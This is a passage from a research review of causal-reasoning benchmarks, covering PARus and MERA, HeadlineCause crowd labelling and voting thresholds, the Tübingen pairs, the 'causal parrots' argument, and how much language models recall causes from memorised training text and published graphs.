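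Iazykova and colleagues used version 1.1 in their study. That version addressed problems that users had reported earlier, mainly leaked data, uneven labels and small datasets. In the original RUSSE, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, one model had reached almost 99% against about 75% for people. The maintainers suspected that the test questions had leaked, because the source dataset was public, and wrote 18,892 new ones. They also rebalanced DaNetQA, where 80% of the answers had been "yes", and enlarged and cleaned two reading tests, MuSeRC and RuCoS, but did not change PARus.

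They did not discuss the leak that PARus shared with COPA in SuperGLUE. The PARus test questions are translations of COPA's, so anyone could match them to the English originals and find the answers on Gordon's site.

### PARus in MERA

PARus next became part of MERA, a Russian benchmark for models that follow written instructions. *MERA* (2024) describes 21 tasks covering ten skills, with fixed prompts and hidden answers to prevent leakage. PARus has ten prompts. Each gives the situation and the two alternatives, specifies whether to look for the cause or the effect, and requires a single digit, 1 or 2, as the answer. In January 2024, a small model from Google scored 46.8%, about chance, according to MERA's *Google's UMT5 Base* (2024). At that time, the MERA team found that open models were still far behind people across the whole benchmark.

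Two years later, the best scores were close to the human one. The next table draws on MERA's results pages for *GPT-5.2* (2025), *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) and *GPT-5.4* (2026). GigaChat is the model family of Sber, the Russian bank whose researchers led the work on Russian SuperGLUE.

| Model | Date | PARus accuracy | Place on PARus | Place overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 76.0% | 274 | 15 |
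| GigaChat-3.1-Ultra | March 2026 | 95.6% | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% | 226 | 6 |
| People | | 98.2% | | |

GPT-5.4 scored below 225 other models on PARus, which probably understates its commonsense knowledge. It came first on the Russian Winograd questions with 95.0%, above the human score. MERA doesn't explain the PARus result, but the same page shows that GPT-5.4 scored zero on ruCodeEval, a programming test on which GigaChat-3.1-Ultra passed at least 58% of the tasks. A capable model would score zero there only if something went wrong in how the test collected or read its answers, and a similar fault may have lowered its PARus score. The system prompt, which forbids any explanation, may also have contributed.

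Whatever the cause, PARus and the rest of MERA rank the strong models very differently. If they measured closely related abilities, a model's rank on one would help predict its rank on the other. Scores on PARus are also very close together. Sixth place and 226th place are 12.6 points apart, or 63 questions, so one more right answer moves a model up three or four places on average. For a model scoring 95.6%, chance in the selection of questions alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

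In September 2026, AI Alliance (2026) announced MERA Text 2.0 with twelve new tests, and PARus is not among them. Its stated reason was that leading models had reached or passed the human score on several of the old tests and that the gaps between the strongest models had narrowed. All the new test questions are private, which removes a weakness of PARus, where only the answers were hidden. Three of the new tests cover regional vocabulary, the correction of real Russian texts, and Russian memes, songs and idioms, subjects for which an English original would be of little use.

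PARus can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it no longer ranks the strong ones reliably. XCOPA may separate current models better in Quechua and Haitian Creole, which have far less text online. If it does, the most likely reason is the same as in 2020, that some models handle those languages better than others do.

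## 2021: pairs of news headlines labelled by a crowd

COPA's translators kept its original answers, because the person who wrote each question had made up both the cause and the effect. Other researchers showed people two words, phrases or news headlines and asked whether one causes the other. The gold label then comes from a vote, so it depends on who votes, how the instructions define a cause and how many voters have to agree.

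### Ten thousand pairs of words

Rojas-Carulla, Baroni and Lopez-Paz (2017), in *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables*, collected 10,000 pairs of single words from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first word had to name a cause of the second, as in "sun" and "radiation". Workers had to use common words, and could not submit "dogs" and "barking" if they had already submitted "dog" and "bark". The sample pairs also included "writer" and "book", "father" and "son", and "age" and "salary", so "cause" covered makers, parents and loose tendencies as well as physical mechanisms.

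Two words without context give the reader no situation to judge. A virus causes death, but many deaths in a region might also lead to a new virus. The team discussed this case in its instructions and told workers to prefer the direction with the simplest explanation. The direction is easy to mix up, and the researchers' own paper has "trial" causing "sentence" in one passage and the reverse in another.

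Next, 20 other workers judged each pair, with the two words in random order. They could answer that the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or there is no causal relation. At least 18 of the 20 agreed on only 1,970 pairs, and the team ran its experiments on just those. The other 8,030 pairs may still be good. If 80% of all workers would agree on the answer to each pair, at least 18 of 20 would agree about 21% of the time, close to the 19.7% of pairs that passed.

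The program had to identify which word in a pair was the cause, so chance level is 50%. The best simple rule picked the word that more often comes first in Wikipedia sentences containing both, and it scored 59%. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' main method described each word by its association with 10,000 common words, then applied a technique designed for pairs of measured variables, and it scored 75%. An ordinary classifier that could use each of the 10,000 associations as a separate clue scored 85%. They suspected that the classifier relied on biases in the pairs, which might include words like "death" usually being effects.

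All of these pairs are causal, so they test only the direction of a link. Testing whether a link exists also requires non-causal pairs, and how researchers choose them affects the difficulty. In *CausalBERT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested models on four sets that mix causal and non-causal pairs. One set labels "vaccine" and "fever" as causal and "aliens" and "space" as non-causal. Another draws on a report about global security trends, and its non-causal pairs come from random matching.

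Half of the pairs in each set are causal, so a program that labels every pair causal has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. Several older methods, including PMI, had almost exactly these figures, so in effect they answered "causal" every time. CausalBERT's best F1 scores were between 79.4% and 84.2%, but the team monitored performance on these same four sets during training, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on new pairs.

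### Choosing headlines to compare

Gusev and Tikhonov published HeadlineCause, a dataset of real news headlines, in 2021. News aggregators, which group stories from many websites, need to detect whether one story follows from another, repeats it or makes it out of date. The researchers used headlines without the articles because almost every headline states a single fact.

The headlines come from two collections. One holds more than 800,000 items published by the Russian news site Lenta between 1999 and 2020. The other, from a contest run by the messaging service Telegram, covers hundreds of sources in more than ten languages from October 2019 to May 2020. Since Lenta publishes in Russian, the English pairs must all come from the Telegram collection, whose eight months include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

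Two headlines picked at random would hardly ever be cause and effect, so the researchers used four filters to find promising pairs:

- one article contains a hyperlink to the other;
- both articles come from the same website;
- the headlines are close in meaning, according to a neural network that represents sentences as lists of numbers;
- the headlines name different places.

The first two filters had the most effect. The researchers had no fixed scheme for combining the filters and added some in response to problems, such as the filter for places, which they introduced when an early model kept linking similar events in different locations. The two articles are connected by a hyperlink in 87% of the English pairs and 45% of the Russian ones. Many of the non-causal pairs are therefore related stories, which are harder to tell from causal pairs than a pair like "aliens" and "space" is.

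Their models also labelled some headlines as causes without using the other headline, much as RoBERTa could often answer COPA questions from the alternatives alone. To counter this, the researchers trained a classifier on single headlines to estimate how likely each was to be a cause or an effect. They then built non-causal pairs from the headlines with the highest estimates and had workers label those too.

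To check for remaining cues, the researchers trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and measured its ROC AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen causal pair above a randomly chosen non-causal one. Guessing gives 50%, and the classifier reached 62% in English and 71% in Russian. The researchers concluded that there were "no huge leaks", but the Russian figure suggests that word choice reveals a fair amount about the label.

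### What counted as a cause

Under Gusev and Tikhonov's necessity rule, headline A causes headline B if B would be impossible without A. The *Annotation guideline* for English-speaking workers also includes opinions, details and comments, as well as "true causes". A governor's defence of a purchase therefore counts as an effect of the purchase, and a surgeon's remarks about a broken toe would count as an effect of the fracture. A model can often recognise a comment on an event without knowing what caused the event, so some causal labels test knowledge of how news stories follow one another more than knowledge of causes.

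The relation also had to be clear from the headlines alone. In one worked example, police open a negligence inquiry into a woman's death, and the post-mortem is postponed. The right answer is "other relationship", because the order of events is unknown. Workers had to choose that answer whenever they were in doubt, so pairs with a doubtful causal link tended to be labelled non-causal.

A headline refutes another if it makes the other irrelevant. This covers denials but also a new death toll, a later match score, or the news that a man has been charged when an earlier headline said that he would be. Gusev and Tikhonov treat refutations as a kind of effect, since nobody can deny or update a report that doesn't exist. If B refutes A, then A is the cause. Workers chose among seven answers, which the researchers also merged into three:

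| Worker's answer | Label in the three-class version |
|---|---|
| A causes B, or B refutes A | A causes B |
| B causes A, or A refutes B | B causes A |
| Same titles, other relationship, or no relationship | No causality |

### Workers and pay

The researchers used Toloka, the crowdsourcing site that also supplied PARus's human score. To qualify, workers had to get 70% of the training examples right and then 80% of an exam. The researchers also mixed control items into the ordinary work and required 80% on those. They had no separate language test, because they expected these thresholds to exclude anyone who couldn't read the headlines well enough.

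Someone choosing at random among seven answers would almost never meet the thresholds. The thresholds are less useful for catching a worker who labels clear pairs well and doubtful ones badly, because the researchers must be sure of a control item's answer, so control items are likely to be clearer pairs.

Ten workers judged each of the 21,727 pairs, at a total cost of $2,173, or one cent per judgement. The estimated wage was $1.13 an hour, which implies about 32 seconds per judgement. That is enough time to read two headlines, but not to look up an unfamiliar name such as Kevin Stitt. The researchers originally paid 45 cents an hour, but raised the wage because it was below the Russian minimum. The *Dataset Card for HeadlineCause* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, still lists the old wage and a budget of $870.

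### Ten votes on one pair

Gusev and Tikhonov took the most popular answer as the label and kept a pair only if at least 70% of its workers had chosen that answer. They applied this rule separately to the seven-class and three-class versions. Suppose that headline A says a city will close a bridge for six months, and headline B says the mayor now expects the closure to last two months. Ten workers vote as follows:

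| Answer | Votes | Three-class label |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 4 | A causes B |
| B refutes A | 3 | A causes B |
| Linked in another way | 2 | No causality |
| Not linked | 1 | No causality |

In the seven-class version, the most popular answer has only four votes, so the pair is excluded. In the three-class version, "A causes B" has seven votes and "no causality" has three, so the pair is kept. If three of those seven workers had chosen "A refutes B" instead, their votes would have counted for the opposite direction. The split would have been four, three and three, and the pair would have been excluded from both versions.

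Merging the answers also hides some disagreement. If five workers think two headlines report the same event and the other five see no connection between them, the pair appears in the three-class version as a unanimous "no causality".

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled | 10,078 | 11,649 |
| Passed the 70% cut, three classes | 5,713 | 9,880 |
| Left after the check on dates | 5,416 (54%) | 9,553 (82%) |
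| Passed the 70% cut, seven classes | 2,700 | 7,415 |
| Left after the check on dates | 2,512 (25%) | 7,143 (61%) |
| Krippendorff's alpha, three classes, all pairs | 0.289 | 0.598 |
| The same, pairs with seven or more matching votes | 0.458 | 0.708 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, seven classes, all pairs | 0.255 | 0.548 |
| The same, pairs with seven or more matching votes | 0.551 | 0.733 |

The cut raises alpha by removing headline pairs that divided the workers, although no worker changed a vote. Alpha for English is still modest, partly because a headline pair can pass with a seven-to-three split. Ten workers form 45 pairs of workers, and in such a split at most 21 + 3 = 24 of those pairs agree, or 53%. "No causality" is also by far the most common label, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers alpha.

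How strictly a voting rule filters items depends on the number of voters and the share who must agree. The next table gives the probability that an item passes each of three rules used in this field, given the share of all readers who would choose the intended answer.

| Readers who would choose the answer | COPA: 2 of 2 | HeadlineCause: 7 of 10 | Word pairs of 2017: 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 17% | 0.02% |
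| 60% | 36% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 49% | 65% | 4% |
| 80% | 64% | 88% | 21% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 68% |

HeadlineCause's rule separates clear items from doubtful ones better than COPA's, but it admits most items on which three readers in ten disagree. It is also a much weaker check on "no causality" labels than on causal ones. If workers answered "no causality" 70% of the time without reading, and picked each causal direction 15% of the time, about 65% of pairs would pass with the label "no causality", but fewer than one in 3,000 would pass with a causal label. The screening should have excluded such workers, but tired or hurried workers would cause a milder form of the same problem.

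### Effects that came before their causes

Finally, the researchers removed pairs in which the supposed effect was published before its cause. Of all the labelled pairs, this applied to 981 English ones (10%) and 540 Russian ones (5%). Judging from the counts before and after the check, it removed 297 English pairs and 327 Russian pairs that had passed the three-class cut. That left 1,330 causal pairs in English and 2,397 in Russian. About 18% of the English causal labels and 12% of the Russian ones had therefore put the cause after the effect, even though at least seven in ten workers had agreed on them.

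Some of those labels may have been right, because one website can be slower than another to report an event. But in 202 English and 132 Russian pairs with high agreement, the headline labelled as the cause was published after the one labelled as the effect, even though both articles came from the same site.

The check can find only errors of direction. If workers mistook some merely related pairs for causal ones and chose the direction without regard to time, roughly half of those mistakes would happen to run forwards in time and remain in the data. In the worst case, a couple of hundred or more of the 1,330 English causal labels could be wrong.

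### Why English-speaking workers agreed less

All ten workers agreed on 46% of the Russian pairs in the three-class version, but on only 10% of the English ones. Gusev and Tikhonov thought this difference was partly due to the workers. Of the 180 people who labelled English headlines, the largest groups came from India (26), Kenya (24) and the Philippines (19), and most were probably not native speakers. The 457 people who labelled Russian headlines were a more uniform group.

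They also thought the English headlines were harder, because those headlines came from a wider range of news agencies and mentioned more people and places, including local ones. Readers from other countries may not recognize the local names.

The filters probably also widened the gap in alpha. Most English pairs were linked articles, which reasonable people can label differently, while the Russian set had more unrelated pairs. In the seven-class version, 36% of the Russian pairs and 21% of the English ones are labelled "no relationship". The gap therefore does not measure how much better the Russian workers were at recognising causes.

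### What happens to disputed pairs

Gusev and Tikhonov acknowledged that a majority vote with a cut-off might leave only simple pairs. They tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates how reliable each worker is and weights their labels accordingly. Models trained on the resulting labels did badly, so they dropped the method early. They did not know whether the method was at fault or had let in harder examples. If the examples were harder, dropping the method made the dataset easier for models.

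Later work on news events gives an idea of what a cut-off discards. For *CRAB*, Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023) took 20 major news stories and asked seven workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly one event in a story had caused another. Of the 2,730 pairs, 61% had final scores between 20 and 80, so most were neither clearly causal nor clearly unrelated. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28, almost the same as for HeadlineCause's English pairs before the cut.

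Romanou and colleagues kept the difficult pairs and sorted all the pairs into four bands by average rating. They sent 26.7% of the pairs, those that fell near the edge of a band and on which workers had differed widely, to three experts, who reached an alpha of 0.70. The experts had an easier task than the workers, though, since they saw the average rating and only had to choose between neighbouring bands. Most of the language models the team tested, including GPT-4, did poorly.

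For the 1,320 Reddit posts labelled without GPT-4o's help, Ding and colleagues had five trained people judge each post separately and a sixth lead a discussion of any disagreements. This keeps every post, but the final label doesn't show whether people disagreed. HeadlineCause keeps some of that information by giving the share of workers who chose each pair's label. Researchers can therefore test models on the unanimous pairs alone, but not on pairs with less than 70% agreement.

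Cui and colleagues distinguish two reasons people may be unsure about a causal claim. They may lack information about the situation, or the link itself may be irregular, as with smokers who never develop lung cancer. Adding more workers can't remove either kind of doubt. If the headlines don't show whether the post-mortem was delayed before or after the police inquiry began, asking a hundred people would measure the split in opinion more precisely but would not settle the order of events.

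### Classifier scores

The main classifier was the large version of XLM-R, the multilingual model used for XCOPA. Gusev and Tikhonov fine-tuned it on the earliest 80% of the English and Russian pairs and tested it on the latest 10%, so that the test would include unfamiliar people and events. They included every training pair in both orders and added some copies with typing errors. The results for the three-class version are averages over three runs.

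| | English (542 pairs) | Russian (957 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no causality" | 78% | 82% |
| XLM-R, accuracy | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| XLM-R, F1 for "no causality" | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| XLM-R, F1 for "A causes B" | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| XLM-R, F1 for "B causes A" | 70.0% | 69.9% |

XLM-R made about 57 mistakes on the English test pairs, compared with 121 for a program that always answers "no causality", and it also halved the errors in Russian. An accuracy of about 90% makes this improvement look much larger than it is. On the causal labels, which are the purpose of the dataset, XLM-R's F1 scores were only 70% to 77%.

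The researchers' preferred measure was ROC AUC, which was 96.3% in English and 95.6% in Russian. They merged the two causal directions to calculate it, so a model would not be penalized for confusing cause with effect. ROC AUC also does not reflect how rare causal pairs are. A model that found 100 of the 121 causal pairs in the English test and wrongly flagged only 5% of the 421 others would still raise 21 false alarms, about one for every five causal pairs it found.

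There is no separate measurement of human accuracy, but the votes give an estimate. On the pairs that passed the cut, the average worker chose the winning label 83% of the time in English and 92% in Russian. These figures are slightly too high, because each worker's vote helped decide the winner. XLM-R therefore matched the majority label more often than a typical worker did in English, and about as often in Russian. Since the average worker disagreed with the label on about one English pair in six, some of the model's remaining errors are probably errors in the labels.

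The model's accuracy also rose almost linearly with the share of workers who had agreed on a pair. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their word pairs. In the seven-class version, which keeps only a quarter of the English pairs, F1 for "A causes B" was 94.3% in English, 19 points higher than in the three-class version, although the model had more labels to choose from. This F1 was measured on only 43 test pairs, and causal pairs are more common in that version, which also tends to raise F1. Even so, the stricter selection of pairs probably explains much of the gain.

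Swapping the two headlines tested more directly whether the model could identify the direction of causation. If the first headline causes the second, the label should change from "A causes B" to "B causes A" after the swap. The best model failed to change its answer correctly for 22.0% of the English causal pairs and 12.2% of the Russian ones, even though it had trained on both orders. Its answers apparently depended partly on which headline came first. Pairs worded as explicit refutations but naming different places should not count as linked, and the model misclassified 9.5% of the English ones and 2.9% of the Russian ones.

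Collecting refutations was one of the researchers' main goals, and they acknowledged that they did not reach it. Only 95 of the English pairs in the seven-class version are refutations, including 13 in the test set. The F1 for one of the two refutation labels was 25.7%, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points between runs, which is too unstable to interpret.

They also trained GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI, to write a likely effect for a given headline. For a headline about armed protesters entering the Michigan state capitol, one output was that there would be more arrests. Another had the protesters both demanding and condemning a lockdown.

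### Later models

No one seems to have published a newer model's results on HeadlineCause. The dataset is not in the main table of benchmarks in Cui and colleagues' survey, and the leaderboard section on its Hugging Face page is empty.

The closest recent evidence comes from Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, who tested 13 open models on texts from 12 other datasets, including COPA. The models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, had to decide whether a text contains a causal link and then extract the cause and the effect. The best model at deciding averaged 49.6%, and its score depended heavily on the type of text:

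| Type of text | Best model's detection score |
|---|---|
| Causal word present, one sentence | 47.7% |
| No causal word, one sentence | 66.0% |
| Causal word present, several sentences | 50.6% |
| No causal word, several sentences | 34.0% |

The last row is the most similar to HeadlineCause, which always puts the two events in separate texts. The low scores for texts with a causal word are partly by design, because the non-causal examples there also contain such words, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown". Several weaker models scored below 5%, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so they may have answered "no" almost every time or failed to follow the required format.

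Anuyah and colleagues labelled texts more strictly than Gusev and Tikhonov. Their eight annotators, who had scored at least 83% on a screening test, labelled any uncertain text as non-causal, and the team kept only items with full agreement. This works well for explicit statements but less well for implicit relations, because some texts that most readers would understand as causal may be labelled non-causal. A model that inferred the causal link in such a text would lose points.

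Current models' scores on HeadlineCause would be hard to interpret. Testing on the latest headlines worked in 2021 because the classifier had not trained on those events. Current models have probably read about the same events and what followed them, since the test headlines date from 2020 or earlier. They may also have read the labelled pairs themselves, which have been public since 2021. New headlines would avoid both problems, and labelling a thousand pairs would cost about $1,000 even at ten times the 2021 wage.

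## 2022 to 2025: recalled causes and memorised benchmarks

Gusev and Tikhonov needed thousands of labelled pairs of headlines to teach a program which headline in a pair caused the other. From 2022, researchers instead named two variables and asked large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 which one causes the other. They gave the models no measurements and no training on the task. A typical pair is altitude and temperature. Most people know that air is colder higher up a mountain, and that warming a village would not change its altitude. The models often answered correctly, but researchers disagreed about what that meant.

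### The Tübingen pairs

The best-known scores of this kind come from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which researchers had collected for a very different purpose. They wanted to test programs that find the direction of a cause from numbers alone. Correlation can't do this, because altitude correlates with temperature exactly as strongly as temperature does with altitude. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, describe methods that look for subtler asymmetries. One family of methods assumes that the effect is some function of the cause plus random noise that doesn't depend on the cause:

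Y = f(X) + N

The program fits a curve that predicts Y from X and checks whether the errors depend on X. It then does the same in reverse and picks the direction in which the errors depend less on the input. Suppose X takes the whole numbers from 1 to 10 equally often, and Y is X plus −1, 0 or 1 at random. Y then varies around X by the same amount whatever X is. In reverse, a Y of 5 leaves three possible values of X, but a Y of 0 leaves only one. The errors in predicting X therefore depend on Y, so the program picks X as the cause.

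The set grew out of eight pairs for a competition, described in *Distinguishing between cause and effect* (2010). Its makers used common sense to judge the causal direction, and chose pairs on which they expected everyone to agree. The 2014 version had 100 pairs from 37 data sources, and there are now 108. They come from fields such as meteorology, biology and economics, and *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) gives age and hourly wage as an example. On the download page, *Database with cause-effect pairs*, the makers say they looked for data with a known direction but do not guarantee that every label is correct.

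For each item, a language model receives the names of the variables, which the statistical programs never see, but none of the numbers. In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 chose the right direction for about 97% of the pairs. According to *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 and GPT-4 also beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets.

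Because the labels rest largely on common sense, GPT-4's score of 97% is good evidence that it shares the makers' common sense about altitude and wages, but no evidence that it can discover causes from data, which the set was meant to test. Some labels are also debatable. In pair 85, the supposed cause is the week in which a cow's milk was measured, and the effect is the milk's protein content. Presumably the protein content depends on changes in the cow over those weeks, not on the date itself. A score of 97% means about three errors in 108 pairs, so a few doubtful labels are enough to make the last few percentage points meaningless.

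GPT-4's training text may also have included the answers, since a public text file for each pair states which variable is the cause. According to Feng and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 part of a data table from the set, and it reproduced 61% of the rest. The training text therefore almost certainly included the set. It is unclear how much this raised the score, because a model can answer the question about altitude and temperature without memorising a table of altitudes.

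### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models can talk about causes without being causal. They start from the structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. The right equations let you work out what would happen if somebody set one of the variables by hand. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone cannot settle such questions in general, so some causal assumptions have to come from elsewhere.

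Their example is that countries which eat more chocolate per head also have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth probably explains both. They model this with three coin flips for each country. The first decides whether the country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads and has many laureates if the third does, while a poor country has neither. One country in four then has many laureates. Among the countries that eat a lot of chocolate, the share is one in two, because all of them are rich. But if somebody made every country eat a lot of chocolate, one country in four would still have many laureates, because chocolate has no effect on laureates in this model. Someone who saw only the figures for chocolate and laureates could not tell this world from one in which chocolate produces laureates.

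A language model trained on text also has only observations, so the theorem seems to rule out its success. Zečević and colleagues point out a loophole, since some of the text is about causes. An encyclopedia article on why mountains are cold, for example, reports what other people learned by measuring. Zečević and colleagues call a process that generates such statements a "meta" structural causal model, because it produces facts about another causal model. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the correct answer is also the one that best fits its training text. The model would then recite causal knowledge as a parrot recites speech, and it would recite false statements just as readily.

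Proving the conjecture would require identifying the process behind the causal statements in the training text, showing that the right answers minimise the training error, and showing that models do give those answers. The paper describes the first two steps as infeasible and tests only the last.

One of their tests used six small causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They asked about every pair of variables in both directions and in five wordings. GPT-4's F1 scores for the arrows ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 on five of the graphs. The sixth, called Earthquake, includes two people, John and Mary, who may phone when a burglar alarm goes off. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about John or Mary and could not say whether they would call. This is a sensible answer, but the researchers could not score the graph because of it.

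Another of their tests fits the parrot theory less well. They stated that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, and asked whether the first causes the third. Some of the things were invented, such as a "quab" and a "blaong". On the six questions that used only invented words, GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all of them right. GPT-4 could not have memorised what invented things cause, so it must have used the statements in the question. However, six questions are very few, and the reasoning they need is simple.

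### Recalled causes as world knowledge

A defender of these tests can accept that models recite what they have read and still argue that this is not a defect. People also learn most causes from others. Hardly anyone who says that smoking causes lung cancer has analysed the medical data, and few readers of COPA's toe question have tested whether a dropped hammer breaks toes. If a model learned from text that hammers break toes and can use this to explain an accident in a new sentence, it has the everyday causal knowledge that COPA's organisers were looking for.

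This reply also has a practical version. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues note in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones. A model that had only memorised scientific facts could still fill in the familiar part of a causal graph and save a scientist time.

Zečević and colleagues concede much of this. They compare the models to people who recall that it is colder higher up without consulting any records. They distinguish knowing a cause from understanding it, and accept that it may be impossible to tell the two apart using only a system's answers, a problem that is unresolved for people too. They also suggest using recalled facts as a starting point for other methods.

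The remaining dispute is mostly about how much the word "causal" should cover. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, divide causal reasoning into 46 tasks and estimate that earlier evaluations covered about 10% of them on average. The lowest level of their scheme includes identifying which of two events is the cause. Higher levels include calculating the effect of a treatment and working out what would have happened if something had been different. World knowledge is little help with some of these tasks, such as Corr2Cause, a test of pure causal reasoning. Jin (2024) reports in *Supplementary data for Corr2Cause* that models do well on it when the variable names and wording resemble the training questions, but fail when these change. COPA and the Tübingen pairs can't support claims about abilities of this kind, though COPA wasn't designed to measure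 them.

The defence covers only general facts that a model can apply to new cases, not memorised test items. COPA's test questions are public, so a model could have memorised "hammer" as the answer to the toe question and still fail a question about a brick and a finger. Both kinds of recall give the same score, and later studies tried to separate them.

### How often a cause appears in the training text

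If models recall causes, they should do better on those that appear more often in their training text. Testing this requires access to that text, which companies rarely release. Feng and colleagues used two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text anyone can search. OLMo's contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the relations they studied, correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

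They then asked the models about 1,900 causal relations from ConceptNet and 814 from a similar collection, each in the right direction and in reverse. Accuracy rose with frequency, and for OLMo the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 on the ConceptNet relations and 0.95 on the others. These correlations are between averages over groups of relations, so frequency must predict any single answer much less well.

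The relations that people write about most may also be the clearest ones. To rule this out, the team invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times each, and trained OLMo further on these documents. Accuracy again rose with repetition, which shows that repetition itself can produce right answers. When the team added reversed or negated statements alongside the 1,000 correct ones, OLMo said "yes" to the correct relation less often. But with nonsense words, OLMo had only the inserted statements to go on, whereas a model answering a question about hammers can draw on everything it has read about weight and bones.

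*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that models did no better on causal questions when the underlying text had appeared in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. This does not necessarily contradict these findings, because the models may not have memorised text that appeared only once or twice. The paper cites earlier work in which reliable memorisation took more than 100 repetitions.

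Feng and colleagues also have evidence that the models do more than repeat a stored relation. They added a short scenario to each of 100 ConceptNet relations to strengthen or weaken it. For example, heavy monsoon rain in a city with poor drainage makes it more plausible that rain causes flooding, and light rain in a city with good drains makes it less plausible. GPT-4o accepted 87% of the relations without a scenario and 35% with a weakening one. A model that only repeated the relation would have given the same answer both times. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios itself, which may have made them easier for it, although thirteen people who judged the scenarios largely agreed with the model (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76).

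### Rebuilding a graph from its name

Many studies of language models and causes use published graphs from BNLearn, a standard collection that dates largely from the 1990s. One of its graphs, Asia, has eight variables, including a visit to Asia, smoking, tuberculosis, lung cancer and breathlessness. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised such graphs by giving it part of one and asking for the rest:

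1. Given the graph's name and some of its variables, GPT-4 had to list the other variables.
2. Given the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, it had to list the other arrows.
3. Given the name and a connected part of the graph, it had to supply the missing variables and arrows.

They varied the share they revealed from none to three quarters and scored the answers with F1. The table shows some results for six old graphs and for one published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

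| Graph | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and all variables | Arrows, with half the variables and their arrows given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Alzheimer's (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The first column is the strongest evidence of memorisation, because nothing in the word "Asia" suggests bronchitis or an X-ray. The second column mixes memory with knowledge, since anyone who sees "smoking" and "lung cancer" in a list of variables can draw the arrow between them. The Earthquake graph still suggests memorisation, because GPT-4 drew all its arrows correctly when given the dataset's name but did not state whether John would call in Zečević and colleagues' test, which asked only about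 the variables.

The zeros for the new graph are harder to interpret. When the same team asked GPT-4 about the same Alzheimer's variables without mentioning a dataset, it identified about half the arrows. GPT-4 therefore had relevant knowledge that the memorisation test missed, perhaps because it declined to complete a dataset it didn't recognise. A high score on this test is good evidence of memorisation, but a zero doesn't show that a model knows nothing about the subject.

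The old graphs are still in use. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports asking a small newer model, gpt-5-nano, for the full structure of five networks from their names. The model reproduced Asia almost perfectly, leaving out only an artificial variable that stands for "either tuberculosis or lung cancer". It showed little or no memory of the other four, which included Alarm. Strict scoring would give the Asia answer an F1 of only 0.50, because four of its eight arrows bypass the missing variable and would count as wrong, even though the medical content is the same.

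### Asia and Alzheimer's

Srivastava and colleagues then compared how well GPT-4 could find the arrows of an old graph, Asia, and a new one about Alzheimer's disease. They started with the variables that have no causes and asked GPT-4 step by step what each variable affects. GPT-4 scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, which has 19 arrows between 11 variables, including age, education and the volume of parts of the brain.

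They also combined GPT-4 with a statistical method called the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every variable to every other and removes a link if the two variables turn out to be independent once certain others are held constant. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. In the combined version, the program keeps every link GPT-4 proposed, regardless of the data, and sets the direction of those links first. The numbers of arrows below are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper's main results, where GPT-4's score is 0.56 instead of 0.54.

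| Method | Arrows proposed | Arrows correct, of 19 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 13 | 9 | 0.56 |
| PC algorithm alone | 20 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Both combined | 26 | 15 | 0.67 |

GPT-4 and the data evidently supplied different arrows, since the two together found 15. The team generated the data from the experts' graph, which helped the statistical method somewhat, and real patients' records would be messier.

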